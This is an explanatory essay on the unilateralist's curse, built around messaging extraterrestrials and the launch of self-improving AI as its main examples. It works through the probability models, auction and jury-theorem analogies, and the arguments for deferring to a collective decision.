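# When one actor can take a risk for everyone: the unilateralist's curse and the case for restraint

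## When one actor can take a risk for everyone

Some acts affect everyone, cannot be undone, and need only one willing person, company or state. If a few actors could each do such a thing and nobody can measure how dangerous it is, should each hold back until others agree, even if its own best judgment favours going ahead? Philosophers and researchers on large-scale risk discuss this question mostly under the heading of the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term for the tendency of harmful acts to happen too often when each actor able to do them follows its own judgment, because the most optimistic actor decides for the rest.

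One of the two main examples is a powerful radio message beamed at a nearby star. Astronomers call this METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, while SETI only searches for signals. Shuch (2015), in *Who Speaks for Earth?*, wrote that a wide range of institutions, businesses and individuals could afford the equipment, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, reports no policy that guides or limits such transmissions. The signal travels at the speed of light, so nothing sent after it can catch it. Scientific American's *Interstellar Message Beamed to Nearby Exoplanet* describes a message to Luyten's star, 12.36 light-years away. Even an immediate reply would reach Earth nearly 25 years after the transmission, and until then the senders would not know what effect their message had. People who have thought about the danger for decades disagree even about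 whether a message is more likely to do harm or good, and the only known civilisation they can reason from is our own. In Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026), Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who worked on the first protocols for a detected signal, urges caution because nobody knows how the recipients would react. Bill Diamond, who heads the SETI Institute, reasons that a civilisation that had survived its own technology would probably be benevolent.

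The other example is the launch of self-improving AI, meaning an AI system that does a substantial part of the work of making its successors more capable. Far fewer actors can do this, since it takes computing power and expertise that only some companies and governments can assemble. It is also less clear than with a radio signal whether the action can be undone. A developer can switch off the machines in its own buildings, and early on that may be enough. But it cannot switch off copies that other people hold or make rivals forget what they learned from watching the system work, and after several generations of successors the people in charge may no longer understand what they would be switching off. The risk is unknown because tests before launch examine the current system, while much of the possible harm would come from its successors. No launch of this kind has run its full course, so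 there is no record for estimating how often such launches end badly.

### The unilateralist situation

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can carry out or block an initiative that significantly affects the others, whether or not they cooperate. In one of their hypothetical cases, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen consider it and decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the Earth's average temperature drops by almost one degree.

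Each of the twenty nations is a capable actor, meaning one that can carry out the act alone. The effects fall on the nineteen that refused as well as on countries that never had the choice. The value of the cooling is the same whichever nation sprays the aerosols, so no nation gains by being the one to do it. Each nation has only an estimate of that value, which may be too high or too low. If the act is bad, it will still happen if just one nation overestimates its value by enough, and the chance of that grows with the number of nations.

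The actors need not know one another or even how many of them there are. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, and realized that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. As Bostrom and colleagues tell it, he first vowed to tell nobody, and others plausibly kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, he decided that disclosure was now in the public interest because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat. It is still arguable whether he was wrong to speak, but by acting on his own estimate he decided the matter for everyone who had kept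 silent.

The definition covers blocking as well as acting. In a spoiler case, any one actor can stop a good act, so the most pessimistic one decides. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto most resolutions. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If an actor had to wait until every other capable actor agreed, each of them would hold a veto, and the group would go from doing too many harmful things to doing too few good ones. "Until others agree" therefore has to mean something short of unanimity, such as a majority vote or the ruling of a body that the actors accept.

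Irreversibility makes the curse worse. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, where there were virtually no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Had the rabbits been easy to remove, his mistake would have taken some money and effort to fix. Bostrom and colleagues note that a milder form of the curse remains when acts can be undone, because somebody has to pay to undo them, the damage may come before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may keep reversing one another's work. When an act is irreversible, an actor that wrongly holds back this year can usually act next year, but one that wrongly acts can't correct the mistake. Preventing the act also requires every capable actor to keep refusing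 year after year, since it happens as soon as one of them goes ahead. The difference between the two errors is smaller if waiting also causes a permanent loss, for example if the act would have prevented another disaster.

The most extreme case is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity cannot rely on trial and error to manage such risks. Both main examples have been called existential risks, though the label is much contested for messaging extraterrestrials. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) describes critics who see messaging as an existential threat to all life on Earth, and others who expect it to make no difference because advanced civilisations can already detect us, do not exist, or would not care enough to look. The argument for restraint also applies to lesser harms, such as those in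 the rabbit example, as long as the harm is large compared with what is lost by waiting.

### Races, free-riding and malice

A unilateralist situation can go wrong even when everyone involved wants the common good. This distinguishes it from an arms race or a ruined fishery, which also involve several actors and a shared danger. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the actors have no private interest, and each is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it.

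In a race, each competitor may believe that everyone would be safer if all slowed down, but still press on because it gains from being first or fears a rival's gain. The natural remedy is to change the payoffs, for example through a tax or a treaty with inspections. That does little to deter someone who wants to send a message to extraterrestrials, expects no profit and sincerely thinks the message will help humanity. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev argued in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that if every civilisation only listens and none transmits, all searching is pointless. He also mentioned an altruistic reason, to let others know that they are not alone, but admitted that it convinces only a few. Anyone who wants to stop such a sender has to dispute his estimate of the message's value or persuade him not to base the decision on his own estimate.

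Free-riding mostly causes the opposite problem. People provide too little of a good that everyone enjoys because each person leaves the work or expense to someone else. In a unilateralist situation where one actor is enough, the group gets too much of the act because no one has to wait for others to contribute. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) calls messaging a commons problem in which individuals may decide the course of history for everyone. That is right about who decides, but "commons" usually suggests herders who each profit by adding another cow, and someone who sends a message need not profit from it.

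The case for restraint applies only to people who would rather not do damage. An argument about honest error will not persuade someone who wants to cause harm, and the defences against such a person are secrecy, policing and physical control.

Real situations often combine self-interest with good intentions. Companies that build AI compete for money and also disagree sincerely about the danger, and a scientist who publishes a hazardous result may be thinking of both the public and a promotion. The case where everyone means well is still worth considering separately, because it shows that good intentions would not be enough. Even if every AI developer gave up its profits, the one that thought the risk was lowest could still launch first.

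### The argument for restraint

Let X stand for the act in question. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Several actors can each do X alone.
2. X is irreversible and affects everyone.
3. The value of X is uncertain, and the actors' judgments of it differ.
4. If each actor follows its own judgment, X happens unless all of them judge it bad.
5. An actor that holds back lowers the chance that X wrongly happens.
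6. Waiting costs less than the loss it averts.

So each actor should wait for a collective decision, even if its own judgment favours X.

This conclusion is stronger than Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, under which actors should act or block alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. The conclusion is also about procedure, and leaves open whether X is a good idea. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) makes the same distinction for METI, where opponents of sending do not necessarily object to a message as long as proper discussion and consultation come first.

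The first three premises describe the situation, and the fourth follows from the first if every actor does what it thinks best. The argument depends mostly on the last two. Premise 5 requires a change only from the optimists, since the other actors would have refused anyway. In many cases restraint also has to be voluntary; *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, for example, considers it impossible to prevent unauthorised transmissions. Restraint makes X less likely even when X should happen, and that loss counts against restraint in premise 6.

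The two premises can be combined in an inequality. Let r be the amount by which holding back lowers the probability that a harmful X happens, L the size of the harm, and c the expected loss from waiting, including the benefits lost if a good X comes late or never. Holding back is worthwhile if r × L > c. When L is human extinction, even a very small r can be enough, unless c is also enormous, as it can be if X might have averted another catastrophe. If someone else would certainly have done X anyway, r is zero.

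For METI nobody can fill in these numbers. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending as

U = p × M − C

where p is the probability that an extraterrestrial civilisation detects the message, M the expected value of its response and C the financial cost of transmitting. The trouble is M, which might be positive or negative. Haqq-Misra claims to prove that no information short of an actual detection could settle its sign. The proof restates the question as an instance of the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. I.e. the METI question becomes a question about whether a certain program stops. This does not establish the claim, since one can restate perfectly easy questions in the same form. The simpler point underneath is more convincing: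 without one observed case of a civilisation elsewhere, more study of the sky or of human history is unlikely to reveal how it would treat us.

Haqq-Misra concludes that a moratorium (an agreed halt) that waits for more information would in effect forbid messaging until a search succeeds, which may never happen. This is a serious objection to waiting for knowledge, but a weaker one to waiting for a decision, because assemblies and courts regularly decide things that they cannot know. Such a decision does need a body to make it. John Billingham and James Benford, in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011), called for international symposia to reach a consensus on METI, and asked whether individuals or small groups should be left to make such decisions. Fifteen years later, *The Search for Technosignatures* still found no policy. The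 nearest thing is a set of principles for scientists who detect a signal. Under the September 2025 draft, presented in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), researchers would send no reply before consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, but a footnote excluded messages sent before any detection. An actor that waits for a collective decision on those messages may be waiting for talks that nobody has arranged, which increases c.

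Each of the main opposing positions rejects a particular step in the argument. Those who think acting without agreement does more good than harm deny premise 6, because they expect caution and deference to do more harm than the mistakes they prevent. Those who say someone else will act anyway deny premise 5, because one actor's restraint would then change only who does X, or when. A third group accepts that naive judgment leads to too much action but rejects the step to the conclusion, arguing that each actor can correct its own estimate for the curse and need not wait for the group.

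Consent is a separate argument for restraint. A SETI scientist explaining in HuffPost why he opposed transmitting began with "Nobody elected us" and said that access to the equipment gave him no right to speak for the people of Earth. The philosopher Chelsea Haramia told Central Florida Public Media that messaging carries a risk of acting without consent, whether or not the aliens turn out to be hostile. This objection would apply even to a sender who had estimated the odds correctly. Meeting it would require the agreement of everyone exposed to the risk, most of whom own no transmitter.

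## Why well-meaning actors acting alone act too often

A short calculation shows that several careful, public-spirited actors will between them do harmful things too often. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, N actors can each carry out the same act. Its true value, V*, is positive if the act would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse is true. Nobody knows V*, but each actor has an estimate, equal to V* plus an error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

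The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. They all follow the same distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. For their worked figures, Bostrom and colleagues use the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of the errors lie between −1 and +1.

Now take a harmful act. An actor wrongly judges it good only if its error is large enough to outweigh the harm, i.e. larger than −V*. The probability of that is

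p = 1 − F(−V*)

A single actor therefore holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1, the harm equals the standard deviation of one actor's error. F(1) is about 0.841, so if only one actor is able to act, that actor does so wrongly about 16% of the time. With five actors, the probability that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58%, and with twenty it is 97%, although no individual is more careless than before. Bostrom and colleagues say that the probability passes 50% with four actors, but the exact figure for four is 49.9%, so it passes 50% only with five.

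The group rarely misses out on good acts. If V* = +1, it does so only when all five actors wrongly judge the act bad, which happens in about one in 10,000 cases. Extremely harmful acts are also fairly unlikely to happen in this version of the model, because few people misjudge them by enough to go ahead. With five actors, the chance that someone goes ahead falls to 11% at V* = −2. The average loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is greatest near V* = −1, where the act is bad enough to matter but still easy to mistake for a good one.

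An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves in an endnote that the probability P that someone carries out a harmful act approaches 1 as the number of actors N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case nobody ever makes a bad enough mistake to act, however many actors there are. Normally distributed errors have no such limit. Human misjudgement may have one for some acts, but it would be hard to know where it lies.

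### The winner's curse

Auctions go wrong in the same way. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why companies earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, sets out their explanation. A tract holds the same oil for whoever drills it, so it is worth about the same to every bidder, but each company's experts estimate that value with some error. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one is likely to win, and it then either loses money or earns less than it expected. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, point out that a company's winning bids are not a random sample of all its bids, because it wins where its geologists were particularly optimistic.

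The effect can occur even when people's estimates are, on average, well below the true value. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among MBA students for jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. John Kagel and Dan Levin found that the number of bidders also matters. Groups of three to five usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, when rational bidders would have gained $4.68. The subjects bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, although they should have bid more cautiously.

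In principle, a rational bidder avoids this by asking what the object is probably worth if their own bid is the highest. People find that kind of reasoning difficult. In another experiment that Thaler describes, 69 students bid for a company that was equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, and was worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners knew the value and accepted any bid at or above it. If they accept $60, the company must be worth between $0 and $60 to them, or $30 on average, which makes it worth $45 to the buyer. An accepted bid loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best bid is zero. After twenty rounds with real money and feedback each time, only five students had learned to bid a dollar or less.

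The evidence from real auctions is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, with different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the companies made money overall, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have done better by bidding less.

A company that overbids at an auction bears the loss itself, and if it keeps overbidding it eventually runs out of money. In a unilateralist situation most of the loss falls on others, and if the act is irreversible, nobody can learn by repeating it. Experience is therefore less likely to correct the error than it is in the oil business.

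### Why more judges do not help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) describe such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make correct decisions.

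Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. They make the comparison in terms of average estimates, although the theorem is about votes. For the harmful act with V* = −1, a majority of five independent actors would wrongly approve it only 3% of the time, compared with 16% for one actor judging alone and 58% when any of the five can go ahead. The typical error of the group's average estimate falls from 0.45 with five actors to 0.22 with twenty, but the amount by which the highest estimate is too high rises from 1.16 on average to 1.87. An overestimate of 1.16 is more than enough to turn −1 into a positive number, so the most optimistic of five actors will usually think the act worthwhile.

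The group therefore has the information it needs to refuse. It goes wrong because only the highest estimate affects the outcome.

### When anyone can veto

In a spoiler case, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if all five signatories ratify it, and each votes on its own estimate of the treaty's value. If the treaty would do good (V* = +1), each signatory has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so the chance that at least one blocks it is again 58%. If the treaty would do harm (V* = −1), all five would ratify it only about once in 10,000 times.

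Economists had compared these two arrangements long before the unilateralist's curse was named. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz contrast an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must approve it. If each person independently approves a given project with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) in the first organisation and p² in the second. The first accepts more bad projects and the second rejects more good ones, so neither is always better.

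Their formulas lead to a simple rule when people are as likely to mistake a bad project for a good one as the reverse. Let a be the proportion of projects that are good, G the gain from a good one and B the loss from a bad one. Leaving the decision to either person is then better than requiring both exactly when

a × G > (1 − a) × B

In other words, lone action is better than a veto when projects of that type are worth doing on average, before anybody has examined the particular case. The argument for restraint therefore needs more than P, the chance that an act happens given that it is harmful. It also needs the proportion of contemplated acts that are harmful, because otherwise one cannot say whether lone action does more damage than vetoes would. A very large B favours the veto even if most projects are good.

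### When actors make the same mistake

The formula applies only if the actors' errors are independent. If all five actors share exactly the same error because they read the same misleading study, they all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance of a harmful act stays at 16% however many actors there are. How much their errors overlap can therefore matter as much as the number of actors.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The table gives the chance that someone carries out an act with V* = −1. In the middle column, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, meaning half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a source they all share.

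| Capable actors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% |

Partial overlap slows the growth without stopping it, because each new actor still adds some private error that might be the largest yet.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors, and the members of many expert panels, share one body of evidence, so their votes are not independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if n voters' errors have correlation γ, their vote share is only as stable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is only as stable as that of about ten independent voters.

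*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures how strongly errors are correlated across openly available models from different families. At most of the measured correlations, a majority vote among infinitely many models that are each right 80% of the time would still have between 21% and 90% of a single model's error rate.

When actors share the same errors, lone action is less dangerous but majority decisions are less reliable. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, shows both effects with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If one wrong belief is enough to cause a loss, the loss occurs 36% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% when they coincide. If both beliefs must be wrong, the loss occurs 4% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% when they coincide.

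People deciding whether to message extraterrestrials probably share many of their errors, since they all reason from a single example of a civilisation. Their errors can't overlap completely, though, or people with the same aims would not disagree as widely as they do. AI developers' errors likely also overlap a good deal, but not completely, because developers read one another's research and hire one another's staff. If so, counting the organisations able to launch a system would overstate the number of independent judgments by an unknown amount.

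### When actors want different things

The model assumes that the act has one value for everybody, so actors who knew that value would agree. But actors can also disagree because they want different things, a case Weitzman (2015) considers in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. His example is again cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere. He cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could pay by itself. Two countries might fully agree about what the particles would do, and one might still want more of them because its crops are failing in the heat.

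Weitzman coins the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others, depending on the amount. In his model, each nation i has a preferred level of cooling, x_i, but all nations experience the same actual level, y. Each citizen loses λ for every unit by which y exceeds their nation's x_i, and 1 − λ for every unit by which it falls short. Weitzman sets λ above one half, reasoning that too much cooling is probably more dangerous than too little. He also assumes that cooling costs nothing and that other nations cannot easily reverse it. Each nation then adds particles until cooling reaches at least its preferred level, so y equals the highest x_i. Weitzman calls the nation with that preference the dominant free driver, a play on "free rider". A free driver imposes its own preferred amount on everyone else.

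To see the size of the problem, suppose that five equally populous nations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, and that λ is 3/4. The level will be 10. Adding up the losses of one citizen from each nation gives 25.5. The best level would have been 1, with a total loss of 3.75, and even no cooling at all would have cost only 4. Weitzman notes that this last comparison can go the other way, so that the free driver's choice is excessive but still better than nothing. (He also shows that, under his assumptions, a suitable supermajority rule would produce the best level.)

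In both models, the most extreme actor determines the outcome, and the outcome becomes more extreme as the number of actors grows. But Weitzman's free driver gets what it wanted and would do the same again with perfect information, whereas the optimist in Bostrom and colleagues' model would regret the act on learning its true value. Sharing evidence, or reminding people that they might be wrong, could therefore stop the optimist but not the free driver. The free driver would hold back only if it cared about other nations' losses or faced a rule it could not ignore.

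In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an actor has misjudged the value of an action or just has different values. One could ask what finding would change the actor's mind. If someone would transmit to the stars whatever the evidence on how aliens might respond, because contact matters more to them than safety, their estimate of the danger has little to do with their decision. Moral disagreement is harder to classify. Two actors may agree on every fact but differ over how much the interests of future generations count. Bostrom and colleagues measure value by the common good but don't say exactly what that consists of. Whether one of the two actors is mistaken about V* or just has different values depends on whether such moral questions have correct answers.

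### Bias and extinction

So far the errors have been symmetrical. Suppose instead that every actor overestimates the act's value by 1 on average. If V* = −1, a single actor now has a 50% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of five actors does so is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues observe that this optimism is separate from the curse, since it would mislead a lone actor too.

If everyone underestimates an act's value by 1, the chance that a harmful act with V* = −1 happens is 2% with one actor and 11% with five. But a lone actor with this bias would miss half of the good acts with V* = +1, while a group of five would miss only 3% of them. Here the curse does some good by compensating for excessive caution. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare. The group of capable actors may also lean towards optimism even if the public does not, because people who judged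 the act harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. The model shows the effect of a given bias, but it doesn't explain the bias or determine its direction in a particular case.

An act with a small chance of causing human extinction will probably turn out fine, so V* has to mean the act's expected value on the best available evidence, not its actual outcome. Standard normal errors also poorly describe how people misjudge small probabilities. Suppose an act has a benefit of 1, extinction would cost 1,000,000 on the same scale, and the chance of extinction is one in 100,000. The expected value is 1 − 10 = −9. With standard normal errors, practically nobody would mistake −9 for a positive number. But an actor who puts the chance of extinction at less than one in a million will go ahead. If estimates are commonly wrong by a factor of ten in either direction (a standard deviation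 of one power of ten), about 16% of actors will make that mistake, and with five independent actors the probability that at least one goes ahead is again 58%.

The basic result therefore does not depend on the bell curve. If p is the probability that a single actor mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the probability that at least one of N actors goes ahead is P = 1 − (1 − p)^N. For extreme risks, p may well be high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model and argues that the curse matters most where data are scarce. Estimates of rare disasters rest heavily on theory, so different actors reach very different conclusions and, in his words, "the curse bites harder". This is consistent with the formula. If the true value stays at −1 but the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead rises from 58%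 to 84%.

The model leaves out time. Five actors who each form a fresh judgment in each of four years are equivalent to twenty actors deciding once, which brings the probability back to 97%. Real judgments change more slowly, so the true probability would be lower. Using an average payoff also assumes that later gains can make up for any loss. That is reasonable for an oil company with hundreds of leases, but not for a risk of extinction, which would rule out later gains.

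## Correcting the error alone or deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for the curse. It applies to anyone who wants to serve the common good and can act, or block, alone. They should do so less often than they would if they followed only their own judgment, by just enough that if everyone in the same position did the same, the curse would no longer make the group act (or block) too often. The principle is a policy to adopt for such situations before considering the particular case. It allows people to act alone, and the right amount of caution depends on how many actors are capable of acting and how widely their estimates vary.

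There are three ways to comply. The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. Each can instead work alone and lower their own estimate to allow for the curse. Or they can all leave the decision to the group while keeping their own opinions. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for this last policy. The case for waiting depends heavily on how well actors can correct their estimates alone, because an actor who can remove the error by thinking harder has less need to wait.

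### Why sharing information can fail

If five actors pool their estimates and act on the average, a single optimist will rarely change the decision. But talks take time and money, and the actors may not know who the others are. Rotblat guessed correctly that other physicists were doing experiments like his, but he could not have arranged a meeting from that guess alone.

The information itself may also be dangerous. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. He and his colleagues imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference and the details soon get out.

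Suppose five such scientists had asked fifteen outside experts for advice. Wider consultation would have brought better advice, but each expert would then have known enough to publish. With V* = −1 and independent errors, going from five potential publishers to twenty raises the chance that somebody wrongly publishes from 58% to 97%, unless the experts agree to be bound by the group's decision.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without proper public scrutiny, and that the benefit of ending this outweighed the help the article might give to countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. That argument would have been hard to test in open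 debate beforehand, because the size of the harm depended on technical details that nobody could discuss publicly.

People may still disagree even when they can share everything, though ideal reasoners would not, according to a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, and update their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. Suppose also that their current probabilities are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aumann proved that their probabilities must then be equal. If one person is at 70% and the other at 40%, each can infer that the other has seen evidence pointing the other way, and they will keep revising until they agree.

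Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps real people much, mainly because they often have different priors. In the case of METI, for example, people's beliefs about aliens probably come mostly from what they assumed beforehand, and exchanging evidence may not remove a difference that didn't come from evidence. Making everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge can also be as hard as sharing the data. And the theorem only concerns agreement, so two people could satisfy its conditions and both be wrong.

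The decision rule can also affect how much people talk. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), the political scientist Timothy Feddersen says that requiring unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. If that holds outside the jury room, requiring everyone's consent before anyone acts may not be enough to make people share what they know.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

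The best argument against needing a rule of deference is that a careful actor can correct the error alone. Her choice changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, since otherwise the act happens anyway. But if all the others considered the act and declined, they probably thought it harmful. She should therefore ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had turned it down, and go ahead only if it still looks good. She can do this without knowing what the others decided, because her decision makes no difference if any of them acts.

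Rational bidders avoid the winner's curse in the same way, and economists call their correction bid shading.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the correction should be in a simple case, where the true values of possible acts and the errors in each actor's estimate both follow a standard normal distribution. A lone actor should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should act only when her estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only when it exceeds about 1. On average, half of any estimate in this model is error, so an actor whose estimate is 0.9 expects the act to be worth 0.45. She should still hold back if three others could do it.

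With four actors, the threshold of 1 lowers the chance that somebody carries out a harmful act (V* = −1) from about 50% to 9%. But the group then misses a good act (V* = +1) about 6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when everyone acts on any positive estimate.

### Why rational actors would randomise

These thresholds work if every actor knows that the others use them too. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers what happens when each actor has to work out what the others will do. It adapts a result about juries from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, a jury must be unanimous to convict, so a single vote to acquit leads to acquittal, and each juror has the same kind of power as a capable actor.

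In one hypothetical case, fifteen scientists could each publish a dangerous result. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist forms an independent impression of which it is, and that impression is right 75% of the time. The scientists care only about the outcome, and they consider wrongly publishing as bad as wrongly keeping quiet.

If all fifteen follow their own impressions, a harmful paper stays unpublished only if they all judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.75^15, or 1.3%, so somebody publishes it 98.7% of the time.

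But a rational scientist would not follow her impression if she expected the other fourteen to follow theirs. Her choice would matter only if all fourteen had bad impressions, and her good impression would cancel just one of those. Each impression is three times as likely to be right as wrong, so each of the remaining thirteen would triple the odds that publication is harmful, bringing them to 3^13, or about 1.6 million, to one. She should therefore keep quiet, which means that everyone following their own impression is not an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no one can do better by changing only their own. With even prior odds, the same holds for any group of at least three whose impressions are better than chance but not infallible.

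A policy of everyone always keeping quiet is also unstable. If the other fourteen would say nothing whatever they thought, she learns nothing about their impressions from their silence. Based on her own impression alone, publication is 75% likely to be good, so she should publish. But the others can reason the same way, and if they all publish on a good impression, she should keep quiet again.

The way out is for each scientist with a good impression to publish only some of the time, with probability x. If publication would be good, any one of them stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75x, and if it would be bad, with probability 1 − 0.25x. A scientist with a good impression starts from odds of three to one in favour. She is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet when the silence of the other fourteen brings those odds back to even:

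3 × [(1 − 0.75x) / (1 − 0.25x)]^14 = 1

This gives x ≈ 0.145, which the post rounds to 15%. At that value she has no reason to prefer either choice, so she is willing to randomise, and so is everyone else with a good impression, while those with a bad impression keep quiet. Real scientists wouldn't draw lots, but some of their good impressions would be stronger than others. If each scientist published only on the strongest 15% or so, the results would look much the same from outside.

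The table compares this equilibrium with three other ways for the fifteen to decide.

| How the fifteen decide | Harmful act happens | Good act withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each randomises rationally | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| One person decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational actors thus avoid the worst of the curse, because the chance of a harmful act no longer rises towards certainty as the group grows. It is 44% with two actors, 43% with fifteen, and approaches 42% with very many. But 43% is still a bad result, and the chance of withholding a good act rises from 6% with two actors to 19% with very many.

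Since good and bad acts are equally common here, the fifteen rational scientists make a mistake about 30% of the time, whereas any one of them deciding for the whole group would be wrong only 25% of the time. So even perfectly rational people with the same aims would do better if they could agree to let one person decide. The agreement would also be stable. Suppose the chosen person declines and another scientist has a good impression. She knows of one impression in favour and one against, so the act is as likely to be bad as good, and she gains nothing by going ahead on her own.

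These results vary a lot with the quality of the actors' judgment. If their impressions are right 60% of the time, a very large group carries out a harmful act 56% of the time and withholds a good one 30% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the figures fall to 24% and 8%. The results also depend on how bad each mistake is. Suppose publishing a harmful paper is bad enough that the scientists want to be 70% sure before going ahead. At 75% accuracy, a very large group publishes a harmful paper only 12% of the time, but withholds a useful one 69% of the time.

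A majority vote does so much better because one ballot decides it only when the others are split evenly. A voter who assumes that the other fourteen are split seven to seven learns nothing from them on balance, so she can vote on her own impression. The count then combines the evidence of all fifteen. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, the probability of error approaches zero as the jury grows under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity.

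Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that jurors can vote honestly again under unanimity if they can talk first, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial. Real jurors do talk, so the reply is strong for juries. It helps less here, because actors who can talk are no longer correcting the error alone, and those who can't are left with something like the 43%.

### What the solitary correction requires

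To reason from the decisive case, an actor has to know why the others have not acted. If she expects fourteen others to follow their own impressions, their inaction is overwhelming evidence against acting, but if she expects them to refrain regardless of what they think, it is no evidence. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how cautious everybody else is, which an actor who has never spoken to them can only guess.

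Silence may also mean that nobody thought about the question. Suppose each of the fourteen others had only a 50% chance of considering publication, and would have acted on their impression if they did. A scientist with a favorable impression of publication should then put the chance that it is good at under 3%. If each had only a 10% chance of considering it, she should put it at 59% and go ahead. Someone who wants to send a message to a nearby star faces the same problem. Most radio observatories have never sent one, but it would be hard to tell how many weighed the risks and declined and how many never discussed it.

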